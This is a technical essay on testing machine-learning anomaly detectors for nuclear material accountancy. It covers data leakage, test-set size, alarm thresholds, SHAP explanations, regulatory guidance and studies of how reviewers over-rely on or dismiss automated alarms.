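US accountancy rules are more precise, although they concern measurements rather than machine learning. Plants must review and approve any revised measurement procedure before using it, and document that they have. The person in charge of measurement control must not be directly responsible for the measurements or for handling the material. Plants with larger quantities of material must repeat their sampling tests at least every three years, and whenever a process change alters the material's physical or chemical composition. They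 must also arrange an independent assessment of the whole accounting system at least every 12 months. If the same principles applied to a learned detector, whoever trains a new version would not approve it, and a process change would prompt a retest even if the detector seemed to be working. The retest should repeat the original version's acceptance tests.

A new version of the model can run alongside the old one before replacing it, so that the analyst can compare their flags on the same data and investigate any differences. If a problem appears after the switch, rollback restores the earlier version. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, rollback was automatic if the model produced invalid numbers or too many of its forecasts fell outside physically plausible limits. These triggers catch a model that has clearly failed, but they would miss a baseline that is wrong by 1%.

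Rollback can undo a bad update, but if the process has entered a new operating state, the earlier version is out of date as well. The inspectorate should then suspend the detector, much as an instrument is taken out of service under the US rules, and rely on MUF and Page's test until a retrained version has passed its tests. It should do the same when a key sensor fails its check or the detector gives the wrong scores on the stored test cases. The record should show when the detector was suspended, so that nobody later mistakes the absence of flags for evidence that all was well.

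This fallback works only if the plant has maintained its conventional accountancy. An operator who has closed the laboratory to save money cannot reopen it within days when a detector fails. Keeping enough sampling capacity and trained staff for a full material balance would use up part of the savings.

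## Testing a detector before it is used

Repeating the acceptance tests on an updated detector helps only if the tests were sound in the first place. A developer who reports that a detector passed, and concludes that it will work at a plant, is making five assumptions:

- the test data are independent of the data used to build the detector;
- the losses in the test are representative of those that could happen;
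- the measurement errors in the test are like the plant's;
- the reported score measures what the inspectorate needs to know;
- any comparison with another method treats both methods alike.

If one of these is false, the result may be correct for the test data and still be poor evidence about the plant.

Developers usually hold back a random part of their data for a final test. Anderson and colleagues argue that this works poorly in nonproliferation, because the data are sparse, the events of interest are rare and the errors are often not random. In accountancy, a random sample of a plant's records can help to estimate the false-alarm rate, but developers have to estimate the detection probability from simulated losses.

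### Test data that the detector has already seen

Leakage means that information from the test data reaches the detector or its developer before the test. It usually makes the detector look better than it is.

Suppose a developer has many years of hourly readings and gives a network 200 hours of history at a time, as Sandia did. The developer cuts the readings into overlapping 200-hour windows, one starting every hour, and randomly assigns 75% of them to training and 25% to testing. Nearly every test window shares 199 of its 200 hours with the window that starts an hour earlier, and another 199 with the one that starts an hour later. The chance that at least one of these two neighbours is in the training set is $1 - 0.25^2 \approx 94\%$. A network that had only memorised its training windows would therefore do well on this test.

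Calibration errors leak in the same way, because a network that trains on three-quarters of a year's hours can learn that year's systematic error, perhaps recognising the year by its fuel. For a sensor with 1% random error and 1% systematic error, the residuals on the leaked test data have a spread of only 1%, and the developer sets the threshold for a 5% false alarm probability at 1.645%. In a new year, with an unfamiliar calibration, the spread is 1.41%:

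$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{1.414}\right) \approx 12\%$$

That figure is an average over calibrations, and the detector would do worse with an unlucky one. The leaked test would also overstate the detection probability, because it doesn't show how much pooling calibrations lowers it.

Each operating year should fall entirely within either the training data or the test data. If a calibration runs from one year into the next, all the readings that depend on it should also stay together. The same applies to declarations that describe the same event, such as an entry and its later correction, or the shipper's and receiver's reports of one batch.

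Shoman and colleagues split the data for their neural networks 75/25 between training and validation, but do not say whether they kept each year's data in one set. If they did not, it probably did little harm to their main results, because they evaluated the finished detector on separately simulated datasets.

Developers can also cause leakage by repeatedly evaluating a detector on the same data. Anderson and colleagues warn that this gradually feeds information from the test into the design. For example, a developer might test 20 versions of a detector on 30 simulated losses each and report the best score. If each version would catch 70% of losses in the long run, and they succeed and fail independently, the best score will average about 85%, although that version is no better than the rest. Versions of one detector tested on the same losses tend to agree, so the real inflation would be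 smaller, but the reported score would still be too high on average. A final test set avoids this if somebody else holds it and the developer can use it only once.

### The losses and errors in the test

A test includes only losses that someone thought to simulate, and the centrifuge experiments showed how badly a detector can do on a loss unlike those it trained on. An average score can hide such a failure. For example, a detector that catches four kinds of loss with probabilities of 99%, 95%, 90% and 20% averages 76%, and the developer can raise the average by adding more of the easy losses to the test. Reporting results separately for each kind of loss avoids this problem.

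They also require more test runs. A detector would have to catch 59 out of 59 losses of a certain kind to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of them. False alarm rates are just as hard to estimate. One of Sandia's datasets has about 100 normal years. If a detector raised false alarms in 5 of 100 such years, its actual false alarm probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Estimating it to within one percentage point would take about 1,900 normal years, which is feasible only in a simulation. With only 30 normal runs, as in the MALTS test, even a detector that raised no false alarms could have an actual rate above 9%.

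Small test sets also cause trouble in other areas of nonproliferation. Anderson and colleagues' paper accompanied a 2023 conference session, and its abstract refers to case studies of validation failures. The paper describes only one clear failure, the image model that labelled spectrograms "curtains". None of the three projects it covers is about accountancy. One, at Los Alamos, built a framework for testing image models on satellite pictures from different regions, which is somewhat like testing a detector on several plants. Another, at Pacific Northwest, examined how well a text classifier's outputs reflect its uncertainty.

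The third project, at Oak Ridge, tried to make the spectrogram model more robust by adding noise inside the network. Accuracy improved at six of the eight levels of test noise, in one case from 25.00% to 40.62%. At another level it fell from 56.25% to 53.12%. All the scores are multiples of 1/32, so the test set may have contained only 32 spectrograms. If so, that improvement was from 8 correct answers to 13, which could easily be chance, and the decline was a single answer. Improvement at most noise levels is some evidence for the method, although the same spectrograms may have been used each time. These figures seem too weak to support the claim by Anderson and colleagues that the method can "greatly enhance" robustness.

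The measurement errors assumed in a test can affect its result more than anything else. Cross-calibration alone took Sandia's detector from nearly useless to nearly perfect, so a test with the wrong assumption about calibration would have given almost the opposite answer. Shoman and colleagues point to the IAEA's International Target Values for the size of the errors. These values set out the performance expected of safeguards measurements. A cheap process sensor may have no target value, and then the tester needs the sensor's own calibration history.

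Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, recommends that data also reflect sensor noise, drift and failure. It would be sensible to repeat the test with somewhat larger errors than expected to see how quickly performance falls.

### Accuracy, F1 and the alarm threshold

Accuracy, like F1, depends on how common losses are in the test data, so the tester's choice of data can change which detector ranks higher. Suppose detector A catches 60% of losses and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal periods, while detector B catches 90% and raises a false alarm in 10%. B is more accurate if half the test periods contain losses (90% against 79.5%), but A is more accurate if only 1% do (98.6% against 90%).

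| Share of test periods with a loss | Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | Accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| One in two | F1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| One in fifty | Accuracy | 98% | 90% |
| One in fifty | F1 | 0.57 | 0.26 |

On both measures, B does better on the first test set and A does better on the second. But if the scores behind the alarms follow normal distributions with equal spread, A and B are almost exactly the same detector with different thresholds. If both thresholds were reset to give a 5% false alarm probability, each detector would catch about 82% of losses. The table can't be used to judge which model is better, because it only compares the two thresholds.

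Safeguards researchers fix the false alarm probability first and then compare detection probabilities. Anderson and colleagues report the same approach for other measures, fixing the secondary objectives and then tuning for the main one. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used this approach to compare three ways of estimating a text classifier's uncertainty, tuning each to nearly the same calibration error, between 0.129 and 0.132. Accuracy was then almost equal, at 67 to 69%, but coverage, the share of cases in which the model's set of plausible answers included the right one, ranged from 70% to 83%. The method with the best coverage took 217 minutes to run, compared with less than three for the others.

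Detection probability at a fixed false alarm probability is an incomplete measure. It applies to one size and pattern of loss. The false alarm probability must also be stated for a specific period, since 5% a month allows far more false alarms than 5% a year. Detection probability also does not measure delay. An alarm in the last week of the year counts as a detection even if the loss happened in January, although timely detection is one of the IAEA's main goals. A test report should therefore include how long the detector took to raise each alarm.

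### Alarm rules that all meet the limit

The probability of detecting a loss can depend on the alarm rule, even when the loss and the false alarm probability are fixed. Among the rules that kept Sandia's detector at 5% false alarms, the probability of detecting the most abrupt loss differed by 23%. Shoman and colleagues do not specify whether this is a difference in percentage points or a relative difference, but the two are close if the best rule was nearly perfect. If the best rule had a 95% probability of detection, the worst would have 72% on the first reading and about 73% on the second.

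The cause was that some of the rules required more off-normal hours than the abrupt loss lasted, so the detector could label every affected hour correctly and still not raise an alarm. This loss was the easiest of the four to detect. A developer who tuned the rule only on the harder losses, assuming it would also catch this one, would have missed the problem.

The remedy is to choose the rule before the final test, using simulated losses of several durations. Choosing it afterwards is a form of leakage. The 2021 paper's favourable comparison with Page's test assumes "optimal threshold selection", but an inspectorate would have to set the rule without knowing what kind of loss to expect. For planning, the worst result among the acceptable rules is safer to use than the best.

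#### Treating Page's test the same way

Page's test also has two settings, the allowance $k$ and the alarm limit $h$, and many pairs give the same false alarm probability. A small $k$ suits a slow loss, and a large $k$ suits an abrupt one. If a developer searches for the best alarm rule for a learned detector but leaves Page's test at a standard setting, part of any advantage over Page's test comes from the search. The developer should tune both methods on the same practice losses or tune neither.

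The methods should also be tested on the same simulated years, which can give stronger evidence without extra simulation. Suppose a learned detector catches 80 of 100 losses and Page's test catches 74. If each was tested on a separate set of 100, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 31% of the time between equally good methods. On a shared set, the tester can look at the years in which the two disagree. If there are eight, and the learned detector caught the loss in seven, chance would produce a split that uneven about 7% of the time.

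A learned detector and Page's test can be compared fairly even if they use different inputs. A learned detector is meant to use cheaper signals, so it is reasonable to give it process readings while Page's test uses laboratory results. The report should then make clear that the comparison is between two complete systems, and include what each costs to run.

### What feature attribution can reveal

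A score does not show how a detector reached its answers. Feature-attribution methods such as SHAP, which the centrifuge study used, divide a model's output among its inputs. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. If $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the variables in the set $S$ are known, and $N$ is the set of all $n$ variables, the share of variable $i$ is

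$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In words, it is the average change in the output when variable $i$ becomes known, over every order in which the variables could become known. Suppose a detector's score is 0.1 with no information, 0.5 with a mass reading alone, 0.3 with a pressure reading alone and 0.8 with both. The mass adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its share is 0.45. The pressure adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is 0.25. The two shares add up to the total rise of 0.7. The centrifuge study's 144 variables form more than $10^{43}$ possible sets, so software has to approximate the average.

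These shares are good at exposing shortcuts. Adelard gives the example of a medical model that learns to recognise the hospital's name on a scan because most of the positive cases came from one hospital. An accountancy detector could similarly learn to recognise fuel age if most of its simulated losses involved fuel of one age. Its test score might be excellent, but a large share for an isotope that mainly indicates fuel age would reveal the shortcut. SHAP exposed a similar shortcut in the centrifuge study, where a model relied on sensors in one part of the plant.

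SHAP has limits as a test of a detector. When two inputs carry the same information, such as a tank's level and its mass, the division of credit between them is partly arbitrary. To calculate $v(S)$, the software must also fill in values for the variables outside $S$. If it chooses these values independently of the variables in $S$, it may run the model on a full tank with almost no mass, which is physically impossible.

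A SHAP attribution depends only on the model and its inputs. If a 3% mismatch between two sensors and a 3% loss produce the same readings, they produce the same explanation. SHAP can help an analyst find the right pair of sensors, but the analyst needs a check standard or a fresh measurement to tell whether the cause was a mismatch or a loss. For Sandia's two-stage detector, applying SHAP to the isolation forest would show only which residuals were unusual, and explaining the network's prediction would take a separate analysis.

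A model can be unsound even when its explanation matches expert opinion, as the "curtains" failure showed. Attribution works best alongside tests on known cases, to find out why a detector failed or whether it succeeded for a bad reason.

### What official bodies ask for

Among the main official documents on testing AI in the nuclear field, only the IAEA's summary of its January 2025 workshop was written for safeguards. At the workshop, 30 outside experts advised the agency's safeguards staff. Adelard's report is about safety, and *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), deals with safety and security. The regulators mentioned safeguards among the fields that could benefit from AI, in remarks quoted in World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear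 sector*, but their principles do not cover safeguards separately.

The closest work on anomaly detection is the RegLab project of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), which brings regulators, operators and developers together to work through a hypothetical use of new technology. The first hypothetical use was a system that looks for anomalies in live data from a nuclear power plant. About 30 people met in Toronto in October 2025, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they prepared a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection. The published findings mostly concern plant operation, however, and nobody tested an actual detector.

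| Source | Status | Main points on testing |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA workshop | Ideas for the IAEA to consider | Representative data; rigorous validation; benchmarks under safeguards conditions |
| CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC | Neither requirements nor guidance | Independent test data; measurable performance; no reliance on testing alone |
| Adelard | Advice to a regulator | Relevant, trustworthy and sufficient data; full retest after changes |
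| OECD NEA RegLab | Findings from a hypothetical case | Independently verified data; auditable justification; new validation standards |

None of these documents sets a minimum detection probability or describes an acceptance test for an accountancy detector. They agree that data is important, and much of their safety advice applies unchanged to safeguards.

Adelard warns that testing a model on a held-back part of the same dataset can show that it fits those data, but a systematic fault will be in both parts and go unnoticed. Adelard also expects almost any change to the data, the algorithm or the training process to require complete revalidation, since even the order of the training examples can alter the model. The joint regulators' paper cautions against moving a model to a new setting without fresh evidence, and gives the example of a fire-detection camera system trained in an auxiliary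 building and reused in a room with safety equipment. Moving a detector from one reprocessing plant to another raises the same concern.

Adelard argues that large-scale testing is impractical for many AI systems because a person has to decide the right answer for each case. This objection is weaker for accountancy, because in a simulated plant the right answer is known automatically, so thousands of test runs are practical. Adelard also argues that testers of ordinary software check the extremes and assume that behaviour in between is predictable, whereas a learned model can fail far from any obvious boundary. This still applies to accountancy, so a detector that catches simulated losses of 4 kg and 8 kg should also be tested at sizes in between.

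The regulators' paper states that no method exists for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component within a system. The Sandia studies do report detection probabilities, but these come from simulations and apply to a plant only as far as the simulation matches it. The regulators' answer is to surround the AI with independent layers of protection. The RegLab participants similarly suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or physics models, or using it only to supplement conventional methods. For accountancy, the obvious independent layer is the material balance. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* states that explainability alone is not enough where the safety stakes are high, which is consistent with the limits of SHAP.

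Other safety principles are harder to apply to an accountancy detector. Engineers can often restrict an AI system's output to a range known to be safe, or bias it towards a harmless failure, such as an access-control system that refuses entry in uncertain cases. An accountancy detector has no harmless failure, because a missed alarm may hide a loss and a false alarm casts suspicion on an operator who has done nothing wrong.

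Independence also has a stricter meaning in safeguards. Test data for a safety system are independent if the developer did not train on them, even if they come from the operator. But the operator is the party under inspection in safeguards, so the inspectorate needs to authenticate the operator's data or collect its own.

The workshop's proposal for internal benchmarks could be the most useful starting point. It concerns satellite images, but the IAEA could build a similar benchmark for accountancy, using years of simulated data for several plants, with realistic calibration errors and losses known only to the testers. Developers would submit a finished detector, including its alarm rule, and receive its detection probabilities and delays at a fixed false alarm probability. The IAEA would have to replace the test data from time to time, because developers can learn a little about the data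 from every published score.

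## Human review of alarms

A benchmark score measures only how accurately a detector raises alarms. Someone at the inspectorate must then find out what caused each alarm, and a good detector is of little use if the investigators usually reach the wrong answer.

### From a difference to a finding

The purpose of resolving an unexplained difference in the accounts is to determine how significant it is, according to *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, an old Pacific Northwest Laboratory report.

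It makes sense to start with the easiest checks. Suppose a plant has a sigma MUF of 2.4 kg and an alarm threshold of 3.9 kg, and one month's balance gives a MUF of 7 kg of plutonium. Reviewers search the records and find a 2.5 kg shipment that nobody had entered, which lowers MUF to 4.5 kg. A technician then measures a standard and finds that the flowmeter on the shipping line reads 0.3% low. On shipments of 833 kg, that accounts for another 2.5 kg. The corrected MUF is 2 kg, well below the threshold.

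If these checks find nothing, inspectors can remeasure the inventory or have a laboratory repeat its analysis of stored samples. They have to remeasure quickly, because solution in a working plant soon moves on and mixes with later batches. The inspectors also question the operator, who may know of a spill or a blocked pipe, and the IAEA can raise the matter with the State.

Reviewers who stop as soon as MUF drops below the threshold will tend to find the errors whose correction lowers it and miss those whose correction raises it. In the example, adding an unrecorded receipt of 3 kg would bring MUF back up to 5 kg. It is safer to decide on the checks in advance and finish them all.

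A difference that remains unexplained goes to formal evaluation, where the IAEA can class it as a possible anomaly. Under the standard agreement, the IAEA's technical conclusion states how much material is unaccounted for in each material balance area and how accurate that figure is. The IAEA does not have to establish who took any missing material or why. In its annual evaluation in 2000, according to the US think tank FDD (2017), the IAEA also considered whether inspectors had done enough to draw a conclusion about the loss of a significant quantity over the balance period, and to rule out an abrupt diversion during the year.

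A learned detector would raise its flag before any of these steps, when there is not yet a discrepancy to resolve. The analyst would first check whether the detector is at fault, for example because of a recent software update or an overdue calibration. If the detector seems sound, the flag narrows the search to one part of the plant and a certain period. The formal process would begin only if that search found an inconsistency.

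Some flags will never be explained. The records agree, the instruments pass their checks and the balance closes normally, but the residuals were unusual for a week. Unlike an unexplained MUF, such a flag leaves no figure to report, so the inspectorate would need a written rule for when to close it. The rule should be the same everywhere, since the IAEA (2014) has committed to uniform processes for all States with the same type of agreement.

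### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an inspectorate tests 1,000 balances, and material is really missing in one of them. The test has a 95% detection probability and a 5% false alarm probability. It will raise about 50 false alarms from the 999 normal balances and will probably catch the one loss. The chance that any particular alarm is genuine is

$$P(\text{loss} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 1.9\%$$

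The chance that there was a loss, given an alarm, depends on how common losses are, and nobody knows that figure for nuclear material. People often expect this chance to be 95%, but that is the chance of an alarm when there is a loss. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Losses per 1,000 balances | Alarm rule | Detection probability | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
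|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One test at 5% | 95% | 50 | 1.9% |
| 10 | One test at 5% | 95% | 50 | 16% |
| 1 | One test at 1% | 83% | 10 | 8% |
| 1 | Two independent tests at 5%, both must alarm | 90% | 2.5 | 27% |

The last row shows why follow-up is worthwhile. A second test with the same error rates, such as a remeasurement, removes 95% of the false alarms and only 5% of the genuine ones, provided the two tests do not share a faulty instrument.

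The false alarms in this example come from measurement error alone, so investigators will find nothing to correct. In practice, investigating some alarms would reveal a late record or a worn instrument, so that work would not be wasted.

The workload could still be heavy. If a detector scored 1,000 material balance areas every month with a 5% false alarm probability, it would raise about 600 false alarms a year. According to Xinhua, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025, so a visit for every false alarm would add about a fifth to that number. Reviewers could resolve many alarms without a visit, but each would take time.

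The rarity of losses also affects reviewers' trust in alarms. With one loss per 1,000 balances, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 98% of the time, and might work for years without seeing a genuine one. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which false alarms reduced people's willingness to act on an automated system's alerts more than misses did. In one of those studies, people monitored a system while doing another task. When false alarms were frequent, participants were slower, and they also made more mistakes when the alerts were correct.

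### Searching for a T with an unreliable assistant

With safeguards in mind, Sandia researchers have studied how a model's errors affect its users. They presented early results in 2021, and Matzen and colleagues published a full account of five experiments in 2024.

The participants searched images for a letter T with a centred crossbar. Each image had ten shapes on a cloudy grey background, and the other shapes were like a T but with the crossbar off centre. In four of the experiments, a simulated model drew a blue box around the shape it had supposedly identified as the T. The researchers chose when the model would be wrong. It could mark a shape when there was no T (a false alarm), leave a T unmarked (a miss), or mark the wrong shape when a T was present.

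Each participant judged 120 images, 60% of which contained a T, and received no feedback. The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them $2 each. The researchers excluded people who had answered carelessly, which left 1,435 participants.

The table compares participants in the second experiment, where the three kinds of model error were equally common, with 37 people who had no help.

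| Model's accuracy | Participants' overall accuracy | Correct when the model raised a false alarm | Correct when the model missed a T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 80% | – | 74% (all images with a T) |
| 70% | 91% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 93% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 96% | 89% | 52% |

Participants did better overall with a model, but when it missed a T, they were less likely to find it than people who had no model. Lower ability probably doesn't explain this, since the second experiment used only workers with a record of high-quality results and the first did not. That difference weakens another finding, that even a model with 50% accuracy raised overall accuracy to 87%, because some of the improvement may have come from better participants. In the later experiments, which used ordinary workers, groups with a 70% accurate model averaged between 80% and 91% accuracy.

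False alarms were much easier to deal with, because participants only had to look inside the box. They still accepted more false alarms when the model was rarely wrong. In the third experiment, people who wrongly accepted a false alarm had answered faster than those who rejected it, which suggests they had not checked. In groups where the model's only errors were misses, participants found between 37% and 48% of the unmarked Ts.

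*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) used a task closer to safeguards work. Participants looked for the curved cooling towers of power stations in photographs that also showed smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam. The model was 80% accurate. False alarms did real harm in this task, probably because many participants did not know exactly what a cooling tower looks like.

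Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues recruited a small number of nuclear fuel cycle experts at Sandia. Their paper *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support* reports that correct model outputs helped both novices and experts. Wrong outputs made the novices less accurate than they were with no model, but did not make the experts less accurate. With so few experts, the study could easily have missed a moderate drop in their accuracy. *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, by the same group, reports that the novices also relied on the model more than the experts did for the hardest images.

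### A later test on documents

The Sandia study *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) is closer to the review of accounting records because its participants were specialists who had to read text and apply rules to it. Fourteen reviewers read short excerpts and decided whether each contained classified information. Some excerpts came with a suggestion from a model. The researchers told the reviewers that the final decision was theirs.

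Correct suggestions improved reviewers' accuracy and wrong ones reduced it. When a machine-learning model wrongly labelled a classified excerpt as unclassified and highlighted terms to explain its decision, reviewers were 25% less accurate than with no suggestion. Their accuracy did not drop significantly when a different, rule-based model made the same mistake without an explanation. Stites and colleagues conclude that the extra information made reviewers more likely to accept a wrong answer. This is plausible, but the two conditions also differed in the type of model and, judging by the design, each reviewer saw only about two excerpts in each condition.

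In a second experiment, seven reviewers worked through full-length documents. Correct suggestions reduced the reviewers' time on classified documents by an average of 42%. The effect of wrong suggestions on accuracy was too uncertain to interpret, but reviewers were more confident when they agreed with a wrong "unclassified" suggestion than when they correctly rejected one.

### How far the results apply to accounts

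No published study appears to have tested people reviewing a machine-learning detector's alarms on nuclear material accounts. The image experiments are a loose guide to this task.

Participants could settle any question about a T by looking carefully, but accountancy reviewers have to gather other evidence to assess a residual, so they may depend on the model more. However, they have days rather than seconds to decide, can consult colleagues and know that mistakes have consequences. They are also experts, though Gastelum and colleagues point out that an expert who assesses unfamiliar equipment may behave like a novice.

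Targets were also far more common in the experiments (60% of images) than in the base-rate example (one balance in 1,000). People are known to overlook rare targets, so the experiments may understate how often reviewers would wrongly dismiss a genuine alarm.

Gastelum and colleagues advise developers to set thresholds that allow more false alarms in return for fewer misses, because people notice false alarms more easily. They also report, in *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools*, that the IAEA's safeguards department has "zero tolerance for false negatives" for some machine-learning tools. That may be a reasonable aim for image searches, but no threshold can achieve it for a material balance with normally distributed error unless every balance is investigated.

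Lower thresholds also soon add a lot of investigative work. If a balance just meets the goal of 95% detection at a 5% false alarm probability, doubling the false alarm probability to 10% raises detection to about 98%. With one loss per 1,000 balances, the inspectorate would have to investigate about 1,800 extra false alarms for each additional loss it caught.

### Over-reliance, dismissal and silence

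Over-reliance means accepting the model's output without checking it. A reviewer may treat a flag as proof and put an innocent operator under suspicion. A reviewer may also close a case with a slightly high MUF too early because the detector raised no alarm. The participants who overlooked unmarked Ts made a similar mistake.

A reviewer can also make the opposite error and dismiss a genuine alarm as another false one. The base-rate example shows how easily this habit could form.

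Better reviewers can reduce both errors. They cannot do anything about a loss that raises no alarm if alarms are all they review. The chance that the whole system finds a loss is then

$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{loss}) \times P(\text{reviewer confirms} \mid \text{alarm, loss})$$

If the detector catches 95% of one kind of loss and reviewers confirm 90% of those alarms, the system finds about 86% of those losses. If the detector catches only 20% of another kind, the system finds at most 20%, even with perfect reviewers. More training, better explanations and a second reviewer all raise the share of true alarms that reviewers confirm, but they don't change the share of losses that the detector catches.

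The model's misses were easier to catch in the image experiments than they would be in a review of alarms. Participants saw every image, marked or not, so they had a chance to find the Ts that the model had missed, whereas reviewers who see only alarms don't see what the model failed to flag.

For this reason, it matters whether the detector adds to existing checks or replaces them. The material balance and the inspectors' random samples do not depend on flags. The IAEA stated in 2014 that accountancy and its verification in the field would remain at the core of safeguards. As long as they do, these checks can still reveal a loss that the detector misses. An inspectorate that cut sampling because the detector raised no flags would lose that protection.

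### What might improve review

#### Judging before seeing the model's answer

Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the model's. Parada and colleagues propose something similar, in which models run in parallel with expert analysis and provide an alternative assessment. The Sandia results indirectly support this approach, since people without a model found more of the Ts that a model would have missed. However, none of the experiments had participants make a judgement before seeing the model's output.

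Having reviewers examine every balance before they see any flags would save them no work. It would take less time to give them a mixture of flagged and unflagged cases without saying which are which, and reveal the flags only after they have recorded a judgement.

#### Explanations and uncertainty

The document study is a reason not to assume that explanations help. Matzen and colleagues also cite research in which people deferred to a model more when its stated confidence was high, so showing a confidence score could increase over-reliance.

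An explanation is probably most useful when it helps the reviewer check the alarm. It could list the sensors involved (which SHAP can help identify), when each was last calibrated, how far the residuals exceed their normal spread, and what share of earlier alarms at that threshold had a known cause. A reviewer who knows that about 2% of alarms are expected to be genuine is less likely to treat one as proof, but may also be more likely to dismiss it. Nobody seems to have tested either effect with accountancy alarms.

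#### Sampling unflagged cases

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged balances is the only one of these practices meant to find what the detector missed. It is more likely to reveal a problem that is common than one that is rare. If reviewers examine 300 unflagged balances thoroughly and find no recording errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged balances contain an error they would have recognised.

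Missed losses are much too rare to find reliably by sampling balances that raised no alarm. In the base-rate example, about 949 balances raise no alarm and contain an average of 0.05 losses, so reviewers would have to examine about 19,000 unflagged balances to find one. Sampling can reveal common faults in records and instruments, but the inspectorate still needs simulated losses to estimate how many real ones the detector would miss.

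#### Recording reasons

If reviewers write down why they overrode the model, an analyst can look for patterns later. For example, if reviewers attribute thirty dismissed alarms to the same sensor, the sensor may need repair. The records would also help an auditor reconstruct a decision and let a developer separate confirmed explanations from guesses before using reviewers' decisions in retraining. No published safeguards study appears to have measured whether recording reasons improves decisions.

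Requiring reviewers to give a reason only when they override the model could encourage them to agree with it, because agreeing would take less work. Requiring a short reason for every decision would avoid this. The reasons given for agreeing would also provide some evidence of over-reliance.

#### Training and instructions

The evidence for training is mixed. In an experiment by Matzen and colleagues with a model that was 50% accurate, participants who overestimated its accuracy were right on 67% of the images where it erred, compared with 85% for those who estimated its accuracy correctly. Teaching reviewers a detector's real error rates might help. But the better estimates could be a result of better checking rather than its cause, since people who check carefully will notice more of the model's errors.

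The researchers also varied the instructions. A general warning to watch for model errors helped people recognise false alarms. A specific warning that the model might miss targets did not significantly help people find them. Participants did better when told that images without a T mattered most. With a 70% accurate model, they found 51% of the missed Ts, compared with 28% for people asked only to classify every image correctly. They seem to have spent more time on the images with no box. A safeguards reviewer might similarly be asked to confirm that periods without alarms are normal, but this would work only if the reviewer is given some to examine.

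#### A named decision-maker

Naming the person who decides makes clear who can order another measurement, suspend the detector or close the case, but it does not guarantee a good decision. The reviewers in the document study knew the final decision was theirs, and wrong suggestions still reduced their accuracy.

### Who remains in control

IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told NDTV in June 2026 that the agency uses AI in safeguards with "human-in-the-loop guarantees" and will never act without critical review by its experts. In an interview published the following month, RIA Novosti's *Гросси призвал при развитии ИИ оставить решения за человеком* (2026), he said that the final decision must remain with a human.

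There are good reasons for this position besides accountability. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, quoted by Lab Manager, says that machine-learning systems tend to fail on unfamiliar inputs, and that both automated and human processes are needed to deal with them. For example, an inspector who knows that a plant has just replaced an evaporator can explain a flag that the model cannot interpret.

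But a promise that a person will decide does not guarantee that the person can decide well. Grossi also told NDTV that the IAEA cannot hire 50 more inspectors each time a new reactor opens, so it needs technology. The same shortage limits the time available for each alarm. If the number of monitored plants doubles while the number of reviewers and the false alarm probability stay the same, reviewers can give each alarm only half as much attention. Under that pressure, they are likely to do whatever is quickest, which may be to accept the model's answer or to dismiss it.

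Reviewers need information from outside the model, because studying the residuals for longer will not rule out a sensor mismatch. Calibration records, operating logs and the original readings can help, and some cases will need a new measurement.

Reviewers need authority because some of that evidence belongs to the operator. A reviewer who suspects a real problem but cannot get the material remeasured before it moves on has little influence on the outcome. Reviewers should also be able to leave a case open without pressure to clear it by the end of the month. If the inspectorate judges them by how many alarms they close, dismissing alarms will be the easiest way to meet the target.

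Grossi was speaking about AI in general and did not describe how the IAEA would review alarms from an accountancy detector, so none of this contradicts him. An inspectorate could test its review by mixing simulated cases with known answers into the reviewers' normal work, then measuring how many they judge correctly and how long they take. It could repeat the test at the busiest time of year, when review is most likely to fail.
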